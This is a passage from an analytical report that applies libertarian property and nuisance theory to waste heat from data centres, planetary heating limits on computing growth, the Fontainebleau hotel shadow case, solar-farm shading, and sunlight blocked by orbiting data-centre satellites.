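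The Uptime Institute (2026), a data centre research firm, lists local warming as a new accusation against the industry. It agrees with Masley that roofs and car parks are enough to explain the satellite results, and adds that operators power up servers gradually, which does not fit a sudden jump. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare data centres with new warehouses or supermarkets, so they cannot show that computing caused the warming. The Phoenix measurements are better evidence for a lawsuit because they are of the air people live in.

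### Heat as a nuisance

Prosser's list of nuisances includes high temperature, but Rothbard never applied it to data centres, so the verdicts below are inferences from his rules.

If Masley is right about the satellite data, the hot surface is mostly the company's own roof. A hot roof on the company's own land doesn't intrude on anyone else's property, so most of the 343 million people would have no complaint under the non-aggression principle. In Phoenix, however, the warm air did enter other people's neighbourhoods.

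A neighbour would feel the exhaust if it reached her garden before mixing with other air. A few streets away, an extra 0.8 °C is too little for most people to notice on a 40 °C afternoon. Rothbard's sensory test does not settle this case, because people feel the afternoon's heat but can't tell how much of it came from the data centre. His rule that noise must cause physical discomfort offers some guidance. By that standard, the average warming is a crossing that people cannot sense, so the neighbour has to prove that it harmed her.

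She probably can. Heat leaks into an air-conditioned house roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is outside than inside. If it is 40 °C outside and 25 °C inside, another 0.8 °C outside adds about 5% to the leak. Suppose this adds $10 to a monthly cooling bill of $200. She is paying to remove heat that physically entered her house, unlike a household whose bill rises because a data centre bids for the same electricity.

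She also has better evidence than the asthma patients near a power plant, because every house downwind gets some of the heat and thermometers on either side of the data centre can measure how much. If her house was there first, Rothbard would let her get an injunction over $10 a month. Nozick would let the data centre keep running if it paid her the $10 and could also afford to compensate everyone else it harmed.

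Home air conditioning alone raises overnight temperatures in Phoenix by about 1 °C, according to Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds*. That is more than the average effect downwind of the data centres, so the company might reply that its neighbours heat the air too. But Bramwell's principle of live and let live excuses the households because they heat one another's air in roughly equal measure, and it does not extend to a single neighbour that emits as much heat as 40,000 of them.

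Gizmodo also notes that people use more air conditioning when they are hotter, which heats the neighbourhood further. Rothbard would hold only the person who committed the act liable, so the data centre might not be liable for this extra heat, even though it set off the increase.

### Why clean energy still ends as heat

Electrical resistance in a chip turns current into heat, and friction turns the energy of the air moved by a cooling fan into heat. Better chips do more computing for the same heat but cannot eliminate it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information, and that real computers release far more.

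*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) describes carbon-free energy as a "temporary palliative", because further growth in computing would still warm the atmosphere. Only some clean sources add heat, however. The wind's energy would have turned into heat on Earth even without turbines. The energy in coal or uranium would have stayed stored, so releasing it adds heat. Fusion also adds heat, as would solar power beamed down from space, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

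Balbi and Lingam (2024) show in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that solar panels on the ground can add heat to the planet, because a dark panel absorbs light that the ground or clouds would have reflected into space. For perfect panels, they put the extra heat at no more than about 30% of the power produced. Zhu and Zhu are therefore not quite right to consider the panels safe on the grounds that they only redirect sunlight that has already arrived.

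Real panels can do worse. Suppose a panel that reflects 5% of sunlight and turns 20% into electricity is placed on pale sand that reflects 35%. The site then absorbs an extra 30% of the incoming light, which is one and a half times the amount turned into electricity. On a dark roof, the same panel would add almost nothing to the light absorbed.

| Source of the electricity | New heat for each unit of electricity |
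| --- | --- |
| Nuclear plant, fission or fusion, that turns a third of its heat into electricity | 3 |
| Gas plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity | 2.5 |
| Solar panel on pale sand | 1.5 |
| Power beamed down from space | slightly over 1 |
| Solar panel on a dark roof | almost 0 |
| Wind turbine | almost 0 |

Balbi and Lingam calculate that all human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have emitted trap about 2.7 watts. For a company that burns gas, carbon dioxide is therefore a much more serious problem than waste heat. But energy use has grown for two centuries, and in 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned that at the growth rate of his day, heat from human energy use would rival heat from the Sun within 200 years.

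The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If people add 1% to this as waste heat, or 2.4 watts per square metre, the planet warms until it radiates 1% more. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature rises by about a quarter of 1%. The average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, so the rise is about 0.7 °C.

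Feedbacks amplify the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. At the same rate, 2.4 watts per square metre would warm it by about 2 °C.

Balbi and Lingam's equation leaves out most climate feedbacks. For 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, it gives 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in climate simulations of the United States and western Europe. Balbi and Lingam assume that 6 °C of warming threatens a worldwide collapse of biodiversity and that the planet starts to lose its water at about 42 °C of warming. They conclude that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1% a year.

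### Fourteen doublings

Data centres drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, which is 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their consumption would have to grow about 22,000-fold, or just over 14 doublings, to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight. The table treats all the electricity as coming from sources that add new heat, and it leaves out the heat released at the power plants.

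| New heat from data centres | Doublings from 2025 | If they double every five years | If they double every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as all human energy use today (2 × 10¹³ watts) | 8.5 | 2068 | 2034 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts) | 14.4 | 2097 | 2040 |
| Enough to warm the surface by 6 °C before feedbacks (10¹⁶ watts) | 17.5 | 2113 | 2043 |

If the electricity came from nuclear plants that release three times as much heat as they deliver in power, data centres would reach each level about eight years earlier at the slower rate and a year and a half earlier at the faster one. The full warming would lag behind the heat because the oceans take decades or longer to warm.

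A doubling time of five years is close to the IEA's projection for 2025 to 2030, but a doubling time of one year would require an economy that does not exist yet. *The industrial explosion*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that robots able to build more robots and the factories to make them could double in number in about a year at first, and faster later on. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The 14 years would begin only when data centres started to double every year, so the year 2040 is not a forecast.

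Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long growth could continue before waste heat brought the Earth's surface to 100 °C. At 15% a year, roughly the recent growth rate for data centres, they get 67 years. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space.) DSHR (2026), in *The Kelvin Limit*, objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it got that hot.

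Another correction lengthens the estimate, because Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy that humanity uses. If only data centres grow at 15%, reaching the same limit takes about 39 years longer. Coincidentally, data centres growing at that rate would also take about 67 years to add heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that expensive electricity or more efficient hardware might slow the growth first.

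Others think the limits are too distant to matter soon. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers physical limits such as the speed of light and finds it "very unlikely" that they would block explosive growth this century. But at one doubling a year, a 22,000-fold increase takes less than 15 years.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that the power used by AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold with energy collected on Earth. The estimate starts with chips using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and does not treat heat as a limit. After that growth, the chips would give off 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, roughly 1% to 2.5% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Solar panels in the right places would add less new heat than this, while nuclear plants would add more.

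In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Shulman discuss an economy that uses 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, says this would supply about a million watts per person and come close to what the Earth can sustain. If that much power came from fusion instead, the waste heat from the electricity alone would warm the surface by nearly 6 °C before feedbacks. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's energy and capacity to shed heat.

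Zhu and Zhu suggest moving computing into space to keep its heat away from the Earth. They warn that computers are hard to cool there because heat can leave through a vacuum only as radiation, so large orbiting clusters would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

### Proving harm before the planet warms

Neither Rothbard nor Nozick discussed heating on this scale, so from here on this report applies their rules to judge who would be in the right. A follower of either might apply them differently.

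All the world's data centres now warm the planet by about 0.00003 °C before feedbacks, and any one company is responsible for only part of that. Eight billion human bodies give off about 15 times as much heat, though that heat comes from recent sunlight, through food. If any heat that reached another person or their property counted as aggression, standing next to someone would be aggression. Under Rothbard's sensory rule, planetary waste heat is lawful until a victim proves harm.

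That rule works badly when emissions grow fast. If the heat from data centres doubled every year, then three years before it reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, it would be an eighth of that. This would be enough to eventually warm the planet by a quarter of a degree, including feedbacks. The oceans would have absorbed much of the heat by then, and greenhouse gases would be warming the planet too, so a plaintiff could hardly prove which part of a heatwave came from computers.

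Lliuya's suit against RWE took almost ten years. If heat emissions doubled every year, they would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years, so by the time a court ruled, the heating that prompted the suit would be tiny compared with the current level. A victim would also face the problem of many small contributors again, because waste heat, like carbon dioxide, comes from many companies. Under Rothbard's theory, people could act sooner only if a growing risk already counted as aggression, which is a separate dispute.

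### Competing claims to the planet's temperature

A company that began emitting heat early might claim an easement under the homesteading rule in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*. It could argue that its heat harmed nobody when it started, so anyone harmed later should complain to the companies that came after it.

This argument is stronger for heat than for carbon dioxide, because heat escapes into space and does not accumulate. A data centre that gives off the same heat every year warms the planet by a fixed amount once the oceans have adjusted, and the warming fades after the data centre closes. Its owner would therefore have a definite effect to homestead.

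But such easements would be worth little if growth continued. All the data centres of 2025 could claim easements for only 1/22,000 of the heat that would add 1%. If heat output doubles steadily, the data centres built during the latest doubling give off half of all the heat, so a first-come, first-served rule would mainly restrict whoever built most recently.

The rule would also reward waste. A company that expected rights to release heat to become scarce could run pointless computations now to establish a larger easement. Rothbard bases ownership on use, so he might refuse to count pointless computations. But a judge would have trouble telling them from useful ones.

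People who don't run heat-emitting businesses could counter that they homesteaded a habitable temperature first, since they were farming, building and sleeping at it long before there were data centres. Rothbard's rule that first users own as much of a resource as their use requires gives this some support, because growing wheat requires a temperature that wheat can survive.

He would not accept a right to any particular temperature, though. He calls it senseless to say that everyone has a right to clean air, because volcanoes pollute too and "one's air is whatever one may happen to possess". By the same reasoning, a farmer has a complaint only if another person's heat invades his property, not if the Sun grows brighter.

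The counterclaim does not need such a right. A polluter gains an easement only over property that nobody was using when the pollution began, and people were already using most of the habitable land when the first data centre opened. A company might answer that nobody was using the extra coolness its heat removed, just as the doctor in *Sturgis v. Bridgman* was not yet using the quiet when the confectioner began.

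That may be true of a field whose crop could tolerate another degree, but not of a person's body, which has to shed heat constantly. So early emitters could homestead at most the amount of warming that hurts no one. A person who already works outdoors in dangerous heat can tolerate almost no more, and if her case counts, the easement is close to zero. She still has to prove that the added heat hurts her. A farmer in Siberia may welcome the warmth, but under a theory of individual rights his gain does not make up for her loss.

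Left-libertarians would care less about who came first. If Earth's capacity to absorb 1% more heat belongs equally to everyone, each person's share is about 150 kilowatts. People now use an average of about 2.5 kilowatts each, so almost everyone could sell or save most of their share. Shulman's million watts per person would be nearly seven times that share if it all came from sources that add new heat.

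### People born into the heat

Rothbard thinks the law should hold that people who move in near a factory knew what they were getting into and "must adapt to the industrial ambience". A company might say the same to people in the 2090s who were born after the heating began, since they also arrived later than the polluter.

The comparison fails because Rothbard's reason depends on the doctor in *Sturgis* having chosen where to build. A child does not choose to be born on a hot planet and cannot move to a cooler one. Her parents cannot make that choice for her either, because if they could give away her right not to be injured, an emitter could gain a right to injure everyone simply by operating for a few generations.

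For land, the same rule applies as near the Southaven turbines. A family that was working its farm before the heating began keeps its claim, but someone who clears new land later has to accept the heat already there.

How far the company can argue that its victims came to the nuisance depends on the speed of growth. If data centres double every five years, most of the people alive when the waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight will have been born after the growth began. If data centres double every year, most of the victims will already be alive when the growth begins, and the company cannot make that argument about them.

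### Reflecting sunlight to cancel the heat

A company could keep the planet's average temperature unchanged by reflecting as much extra energy into space as its computers add. If a bright white surface in a sunny desert reflected 100 watts per square metre more than the sand did, averaged over day and night, the company would need 10 square kilometres of it for each gigawatt of heat. Offsetting heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would take about 12 million square kilometres, an area larger than Canada.

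Torpman's doubt about carbon offsets applies here. If every boundary crossing wrongs the person it reaches, reflecting sunlight does not help, since the heat still enters her body. But Rothbard has no reason to object if the company's heat and its reflectors together leave her temperature unchanged, because heat she cannot feel has not harmed her. Nozick could regard the cooling as full compensation in kind.

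For either man, the cooling has to reach the person who receives the heat. White paint in the Sahara doesn't help a woman who lives downwind of a data centre in Phoenix. Reflectors also cool only during the day, while computers give off heat day and night. Even if the worldwide average temperature stayed constant, some places would end up hotter and others cooler, and rainfall would change. Rights belong to individuals, so the people made worse off could still sue, whatever happened to the average.

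A company could offset its heat more effectively near its own site. If it whitened its roof and car park enough to cool the air by as much as its servers warmed it, the woman downwind would be no hotter on average than before the site opened. But if she could feel the exhaust at night, it would still be an invasion, even if her afternoons were cooler. She might accept the exchange, but Rothbard would leave that decision to her.

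Zhu and Zhu propose that AI could offset its heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful, for example by planning better routes for ships. If one joule of computing saved ten joules elsewhere, the planet would be cooler. But a shipowner who burns less fuel has reduced his own heat, and it isn't obvious why the AI company should get the credit unless he sells that credit to the company. Zhu and Zhu also warn that people tend to use such savings for further growth.

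Heat is easier to offset than carbon dioxide in one respect. If a company that offsets its heat goes bankrupt and abandons its reflectors, its computers stop too, so it leaves no lasting warming for other people to deal with. A bankrupt coal company's carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

Large emitters might run out of desert and reflect sunlight higher up instead, with particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in space. The particles eventually fall on other people's land, which is itself a boundary crossing. Mirrors in space put nothing on anyone's land, but they block sunlight that people had been using.

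## A hotel tower that shades a neighbour's pool

In the late 1950s the Fontainebleau, a hotel in Miami Beach, began building a 14-storey tower that would shade the pool of the hotel next door. The tower sent nothing across the boundary, so it was aggression only if the neighbour already had a right to the light.

### The Fontainebleau and the Eden Roc

The neighbour was the Eden Roc, another luxury hotel on the Atlantic shore, which opened on the lot to the north about a year after the Fontainebleau. According to *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), a decision of Florida's District Court of Appeal, the tower would stand 20 feet from the boundary, rise 160 feet and run 416 feet from east to west. In winter, it would shade the Eden Roc's pool, cabanas and sunbathing areas from about two in the afternoon.

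The Eden Roc's owner sued when the tower was roughly eight storeys high. The owner said that the shadow would make the beach useless to the hotel's guests, and that the Fontainebleau's president had put the tower on the north side of his land out of ill will. A judge ordered the builders to stop, solely on the ground that "no one has a right to use his property to the injury of another". He saw some evidence of malice, but not enough to justify the order on that basis alone.

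The appeal court reversed him. It held that the old maxim he relied on forbids injury only to a neighbour's lawful rights, so the Eden Roc could not complain of losing sunlight unless it had a right to it. The judges found no American decision that gave a landowner such a right without a contract or a statute. A useful building was therefore lawful even if it harmed the neighbour and its owner had put it up partly for spite.

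The judges added that Miami Beach could change its zoning rules if it wanted to keep shadows off its hotels. The city had already passed a "Shadow Ordinance" at the Eden Roc's urging, but a court had struck it down. In January 1960 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *Forty-Five Twenty-Five v. Fontainebleau Hotel Corporation* (1960), refused without comment to review the judges' decision.

### Ancient lights and a solar-heated house

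Under the English doctrine of ancient lights, an owner whose windows had received light across a neighbour's land for long enough, a period eventually set at 20 years, gained an easement and could stop the neighbour from blocking the light. American courts at first accepted the doctrine but later rejected it as unsuited to a developing country. It would hardly have helped the Eden Roc, because the hotel was only four years old and wanted to protect a pool and a beach, and the English right covers windows but not open ground.

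The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a third approach. Glenn Prah built the first house in a subdivision in 1978 and 1979, with solar collectors on the roof for heat and hot water. Richard Maretti then bought the lot to the south and planned a house that would shade the collectors. Prah asked him to build several feet farther away, but they failed to agree and Maretti started work. A trial judge threw out Prah's suit.

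Writing for the majority in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982), Justice Shirley Abrahamson held that Prah could sue for nuisance. She took nuisance to mean a "nontrespassory invasion" of someone's interest in using and enjoying land, and thought this broad enough to cover a loss of sunlight. Earlier Wisconsin judges had refused to protect light because they valued an owner's freedom to build, lamps could replace the sun, and growing towns needed houses. She considered all three reasons obsolete now that people heated their homes with sunlight.

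Prah still had to prove that Maretti was acting unreasonably. A court would weigh the harm to the collectors against the usefulness of Maretti's house and the cost of moving it. The majority sent the case back without deciding who should win.

Justice William Callow dissented. He thought an invasion meant entering or attacking, and that a man who builds a house on his own lot does neither. If blocking light counted, so would changing a view, which every building does. He also thought the collectors were an unusually sensitive use of land, like a drive-in cinema, whose owner can't complain about ordinary lights next door. Prah had built ten feet from the boundary, though he could have built in the middle of his lot or bought Maretti's.

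### Rothbard's rule against invasion

Rothbard would reject Abrahamson's balancing test, because he doesn't let the usefulness of an act decide whether it violates a right. He never discussed shadows, but his rule that an invasion must be physical favours Callow and the Florida court. The list of nuisances he quotes from Prosser includes excessive light but not shade. The guests the hotel might lose are like the razor-blade seller's customers.

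Under this rule, a landowner's right to build a wall doesn't depend on his motive, so he may build one out of spite. In 1900 the Wisconsin court let a landowner keep a useless 16-foot fence four feet from his neighbour's windows, which was the right decision on the strict reading of the non-aggression principle. The legislature overruled the court in 1903.

Some later writers on the libertarian side reach similar conclusions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Natural Property Rights* (2025), the law professor Eric Claeys would limit nuisance to tangible effects such as smoke, noise and smells, because this gives everyone more freedom on his own land. Someone who dislikes the look of solar panels next door would have no claim, though she could buy a covenant, a promise that also binds later owners of the land. By the same reasoning, the Eden Roc should have bought a covenant from the Fontainebleau.

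In *How Should We Regulate The Sun*, Mortell denies that anyone has a right to the sun, even when a taller building darkens his sunroom. He compares such a right to a government guarantee of shoes. That is a good objection to promising everyone sunlight, but the Eden Roc wanted only to keep the sunlight it was already receiving.

Abrahamson complained that the Florida judges never explained why light should differ from noise or from water. Rothbard can explain why noise differs, since sound enters the listener's property. Water is harder for him to explain, because a man who diverts a stream before it reaches a mill sends nothing onto the miller's land, yet libertarians often take the miller's side.

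### How first use might create a right to light

The Eden Roc could argue its case better from Rothbard's views on property than from his views on invasion. He holds that a landowner owns only the air needed for the "complete use and enjoyment of the land", and in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* he cites a case in which a court treated flights at 100 feet as trespass because the owner was growing trees that reached that height. If a landowner owns only the air he uses, the air 160 feet above the Fontainebleau's lot may have belonged to nobody when the Eden Roc opened.

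The first user of a resource also acquires its whole "technological unit", which for a radio frequency covers the width of the signal, the distance it travels and its location. The economist Walter Block applies this idea to a watermill in *A Collection of Essays on Libertarian Jurisprudence* (2014). If someone upstream later diverts the river, the miller can get an injunction, because the mill would be useless without the flow. A sunbathing terrace needs the sun in much the same way.

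Sunlight is an electromagnetic wave, like the broadcasts that Rothbard lets their makers own even over other people's land, so his theory has no objection in principle to a right that runs through the air above a neighbour. Put together, these premises yield an argument that Rothbard did not make himself:

1. When the Eden Roc opened, nobody was using the air that the tower later filled.
2. Sunlight came through that air, and the hotel's guests used it.
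3. The first user of an unowned thing acquires as much of it as the use requires.
4. The Eden Roc therefore acquired an easement for light to go on coming through the air.
5. The tower blocked the light and violated the easement.

If the fourth step is sound, it doesn't matter that nothing entered the Eden Roc's land. A man who parks a lorry across his own drive, over which his neighbour has a right of way, violates the neighbour's easement even though he sends nothing next door. Prah made a similar argument under prior appropriation, the rule by which several western states give water to its first user. New Mexico's legislature had already applied that rule to sunlight, but the Wisconsin court did not decide whether Prah could use it. The libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella (2026), in *Libertarian Answer Man*, likewise compares sunlight to a river whose downstream users have homesteaded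 a partial right.

The second step is the weakest, because it treats receiving light as using the air it came through. A family that has listened to a radio station for 20 years has no right to make it keep broadcasting. Unlike Rothbard's broadcaster, the Eden Roc did not produce the waves it wanted to keep, and Rothbard says that a landowner gets no title to radio waves that cross his land, since he has not transmitted any.

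The Eden Roc could reply that it was asking only for its neighbour not to block the light, not for the Sun to keep shining. Rothbard does forbid a landowner to disrupt a broadcast, but he was probably thinking of a rival signal on the same frequency. If a tall building counted as disruption, the first radio station in a city could prevent most later construction. Callow notes that American courts have refused to protect television reception in this way.

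The first step is doubtful too. The "complete use" of a hotel site might include storeys that its owner has not built yet, in which case the Fontainebleau owned that air from the start. If an owner has only the air his building already fills, a stranger could build a bridge just above a bungalow, and the bungalow's owner could never add a floor.

But Rothbard can't easily choose the more generous reading. On *Sturgis v. Bridgman*, he sided with the confectioner, who had gained a right to shake the doctor's land before the doctor had any use for quiet. If a landowner can lose the right to quiet he isn't using, he can presumably lose the right to unused air too.

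The doctor could have noticed the vibrations, because they reached his land. Light that passes high over a vacant lot disturbs nothing there, so the lot's owner has no reason to object until he wants to build. If first use created a right at once, he would have to put up a screen before his neighbour's hotel opened to preserve his freedom to build later. English law gave him 20 years to block the light before his neighbour acquired a right to it.

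### Block on light from above and light from the side

In *Private Property Rights, Economic Freedom, and Professor Coase*, Block (2003) settles disputes over airport noise and factory smoke by asking who was there first. He applies that rule to sunlight only in some cases. In an episode of *The Simpsons*, Mr Burns, who owns the local nuclear plant, shades the whole town so that people have to buy more electricity. Block thinks this violates their rights, because they had long enjoyed the sunlight and so homesteaded it. But Block would let Burns build a 500-storey tower at the edge of town, even though it would shade most residents for part of the day.

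Block developed the distinction while defending private roads. If a landowner refuses to sell, a road company can build a bridge over his land, but the bridge must let his light and rain through. In *A Tour through Walter Block's Oeuvre* (2025), Kinsella describes Block's solution, a glass bridge with holes in it. Block also gives a homeowner a "penumbra" of air above the roof. Kinsella's summary mentions easements of both view and rain. The easement of view is hard to reconcile with the tower case, since most views come from the side.

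To defend the tower, Block imagines the Earth as a cube with a sun for each face. When the sun is low, even a man crawling on his belly casts a shadow across the whole face. If landowners had a right to light from the side, nobody else could exist without violating it, and property rights would be pointless with only one person alive. Block says that people were walking about before anyone put up buildings, so they homesteaded the right to cast shadows and, by extension, to put up buildings that cast them.

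This rules out a right to every ray of light, but a farmer doesn't need to claim that much. The technological unit would limit him to the light his crops use, and a passer-by at sunset blocks almost none of it. Extending the right to cast a shadow from people to buildings also conflicts with Rothbard's limits on easements. If a right to drive carts over a field does not include driving cattle over it, a right to cast a man's shadow does not include casting a tower's.

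Taken literally, a right to overhead light protects very little sunlight outside the tropics. The Sun is never directly overhead in Miami, and in midwinter it climbs to only about 41 degrees above the horizon, so all of the Eden Roc's direct sunshine arrives at a slant. The rule works better if it concerns where the obstacle stands, so that Burns may build beside people's land but may not hang anything above it. This version is easy to apply, but homesteading doesn't explain the distinction, because the residents were using light from the side as well as from above.

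Block says that noise differs from sunlight because noise is a harm people make, while sunlight is a natural benefit. But a river is also a natural benefit, and he gives the miller an injunction. His best reason for treating sunlight differently from a river is practical. A right to a river's flow limits people along one channel, whereas a right to slanting light limits building in almost every direction.

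### A solar farm beside a data centre

Suppose a company covers a square kilometre of open land in Wisconsin with solar panels. An AI company later builds a data centre on the lot to the south. The building is 25 metres high and 300 metres long, and it stands 10 metres from the boundary. At noon in midwinter the Sun is about 24 degrees above the horizon, so the building's shadow is 57 metres long and reaches 47 metres into the farm, shading about 1.4% of its area. At noon in midsummer the shadow is only 9 metres long and does not reach the boundary.

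The solar farm has a stronger claim than the Eden Roc. Its owner built machines to capture the light, the farm's only purpose, and engineers can calculate how much it needs. But the amount could be large. If the right covered all direct light from more than 10 degrees above the horizon, nobody could build higher than 1.8 metres above the panels at a distance of 10 metres along the path of the light, or 18 metres above them at 100 metres. Bronin points out in *Modern Lights* that sunlight often crosses several people's land, so a right that benefits one parcel is likely to burden others.

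Wisconsin has since gone further than Abrahamson did. Its statute *Obstruction of solar or wind energy system* makes any later structure nearby a private nuisance if it interferes with an installed solar system. The verdicts below apply each rule to the data centre's shadow.

| Rule | Does the shadow wrong the solar farm? |
| --- | --- |
| Florida court, 1959 | No |
| English ancient lights | No, because the panels are not windows |
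| *Prah v. Maretti* | Only if the building is unreasonable |
| Wisconsin statute | Yes, if it interferes with the panels |
| Rothbard, if an invasion must enter the property | No |
| Rothbard, if receiving light counts as first use | Yes, for the light that the farm was using |
| Block | No, because the building is not above the panels |

Under Rothbard's rules as he wrote them, the data centre should win. The farm never occupied the air next door or sent anything through it, and he gives no example of someone who gained a right merely by receiving something. A libertarian could use the argument from first use to protect the farm without abandoning homesteading, but would have to add a premise that Rothbard does not supply.

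Rothbard's rules still draw an awkward distinction between equal losses. Suppose soot from the data centre's generators settles on the panels and cuts their output by 1%, and the shadow cuts it by another 1%. The soot is aggression because it is visible matter on someone else's property, but the shadow is lawful. Rothbard could say that the owner has a right to his panels and not to their earnings, but a shaded panel carries less current whatever the price of electricity, so the owner loses more than market value.

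The statute avoids this contrast but grants extensive rights without requiring payment. A landowner who wanted to keep a data centre out could line his boundary with cheap panels to restrict what his neighbour builds. A solar company has few neighbours and chooses its site in advance, so it can usually buy covenants before it builds. Block thinks a farmer who wants light from the side should acquire more land, perhaps 10,000 acres to protect the inner 1,000. The solar company could keep this data centre's midwinter noon shadow off its panels by leaving the first 47 metres of its land empty.

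## Solar collectors in space that dim the Earth

Nobody on Earth could escape the shade of collectors surrounding the Sun, whereas a solar company can move its panels out of a building's shadow. In March 2026 Stephan Kinsella published an exchange about a more extreme case, in which an anonymous critic imagined aliens taking the Sun away and leaving the Earth to freeze. The critic thinks it would be right to stop them by force, but that the non-aggression principle forbids it because nobody owns the Sun and the aliens have therefore attacked nobody.

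### The stolen Sun

The critic accepts that people own sunlight once it reaches them, but denies that this gives them a claim on its source. Suppose a man hangs his own light bulb above an unowned cage, and a stranger then leaves a pet bird in it. If the man switches off the bulb, the bird dies of cold, but the man has only stopped supplying warmth. By the same reasoning, aliens who owned the Sun could switch it off. The critic thinks the same would hold if the bulb had been unowned until the man replaced it, or the Sun until the aliens took it.

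In the critic's other main example, Alice picks berries once a week in an unowned forest until Gerald homesteads the forest and cuts it down. The critic expects libertarians to agree that this loss does not make Gerald an aggressor. He then supposes that the berries powered a machine that kept Alice's garden alive, so the garden dies too. He thinks Gerald is still not an aggressor, because depending on something does not give a person a right to it.

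Kinsella replies that a hard case does not refute property rights. He gives the example of a lifeboat with three people and food for two, where socialism would not produce more food. He also denies that the non-aggression principle leaves people defenceless. The common law protected downstream users of a river against pollution from upstream, and he thinks they had in effect homesteaded an easement by using the water. If people have gained a right to sunlight in the same way, he argues, they may defend it by force.

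The critic answers that libertarian rules exist to settle conflicts between people who want to use the same thing. The aliens are using the Sun, while humans use only what it emits, and nobody thinks humans own the light that falls on Jupiter. Attacking the aliens would interfere with the Sun's first user.

The light-bulb example depends on who came first. The man owned the bulb and lit it before the stranger brought the bird, but people were using sunlight long before the aliens arrived. Making the bulb unowned does not remove this difference, because a man who replaces a bulb supplies the new light himself. In a true parallel, the man would take an unowned bulb that was already burning over the bird, and it would no longer be obvious that he did nothing wrong.

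The berries are a closer match because Alice used the forest before Gerald did, but libertarians could still argue that she has a claim. Kinsella cites the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's view that groups can homestead easements by use. If villagers who have always walked through a wood keep their right of way when someone claims it, Alice might keep a right to pick berries.

The critic's point about conflict is also weaker for solar collectors than for aliens who tow the Sun away. Collectors between the Sun and the Earth take light that farmers were about to use, so both sides want the same light at the same time.

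Kinsella does not say how much light the easement covers or who holds it. *A Plea for Public Property*, an essay from the anarchist think tank C4SS, argues that villagers can jointly homestead a path, but that humankind as a whole could hardly mix its labour with a single resource. Kinsella could reply that each person has a separate easement for the light that falls on her land. But those easements would not cover light that falls on the open sea, which also warms her land because winds and currents carry the heat.

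He also does not show that receiving light counts as using it, which was the weakest step in the Eden Roc's case. The rest of the argument is stronger here than for the Eden Roc. The Fontainebleau could say that it had always owned the air above its lot, but a company that puts collectors in space has no earlier title to the places they fill. Walter Block would let Mr Burns build a tower beside a town but not block the Sun from above, so he would presumably side with people on Earth.

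### The scale of the shading

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of about 127 million square kilometres, and it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. One million satellites of 1,000 square metres each would have a total area of 1,000 square kilometres. Even if they were all between the Earth and the Sun at once, they would cover less than 0.001% of the disc.

SpaceX now has permission to launch that many. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved the company's plan for up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. In suitable orbits the satellites would have sunlight all the time. SpaceX must have one in orbit by November 2033, 10% of them by November 2035, half by 2038 and the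 rest by 2040. Nine companies, five of them American, have plans of this kind, but the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's.

The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). If each were a solid square 75 metres wide, a million would cover at most 0.0044% of the Earth's disc. By comparison, the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle. Satellites that follow the boundary between day and night would shade the Earth even less, because most of their shadows would miss it.

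Nobody on the ground could therefore complain of lost sunlight, though people have other objections. Smith reports concerns about collisions and about how satellites will affect the atmosphere when they burn up on re-entry. The American Astronomical Society says the decision will damage astronomy. The FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

Libertarian rules only partly support these critics. A piece of satellite that lands on a roof is a trespass, but the rules leave out pollution that stays high above everyone's property, as in Nozick's example of a grey-green sky. Astronomers can argue that the satellites reflect light into telescopes that were there first. But Rothbard counts light as a nuisance only when it is excessive, and a court that judged excess by ordinary people's sensitivity to light would not protect an instrument built to detect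 very faint stars.

Dimming the Earth by 1% would take about 1.3 billion satellites of 1,000 square metres each, constantly between it and the Sun. That is just over ten doublings from one million. The planet would lose as much energy as it gained in the earlier example, where waste heat equalled 1% of absorbed sunlight, so it would cool by about 0.7 °C before feedbacks and 2 °C with them.

If collectors took all the sunlight, crops would die everywhere. The Earth might not freeze completely, because collectors around the Sun would have to shed their heat as infrared radiation and some of it would reach the planet, but plants cannot grow on infrared.

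### Mirrors that would light the night

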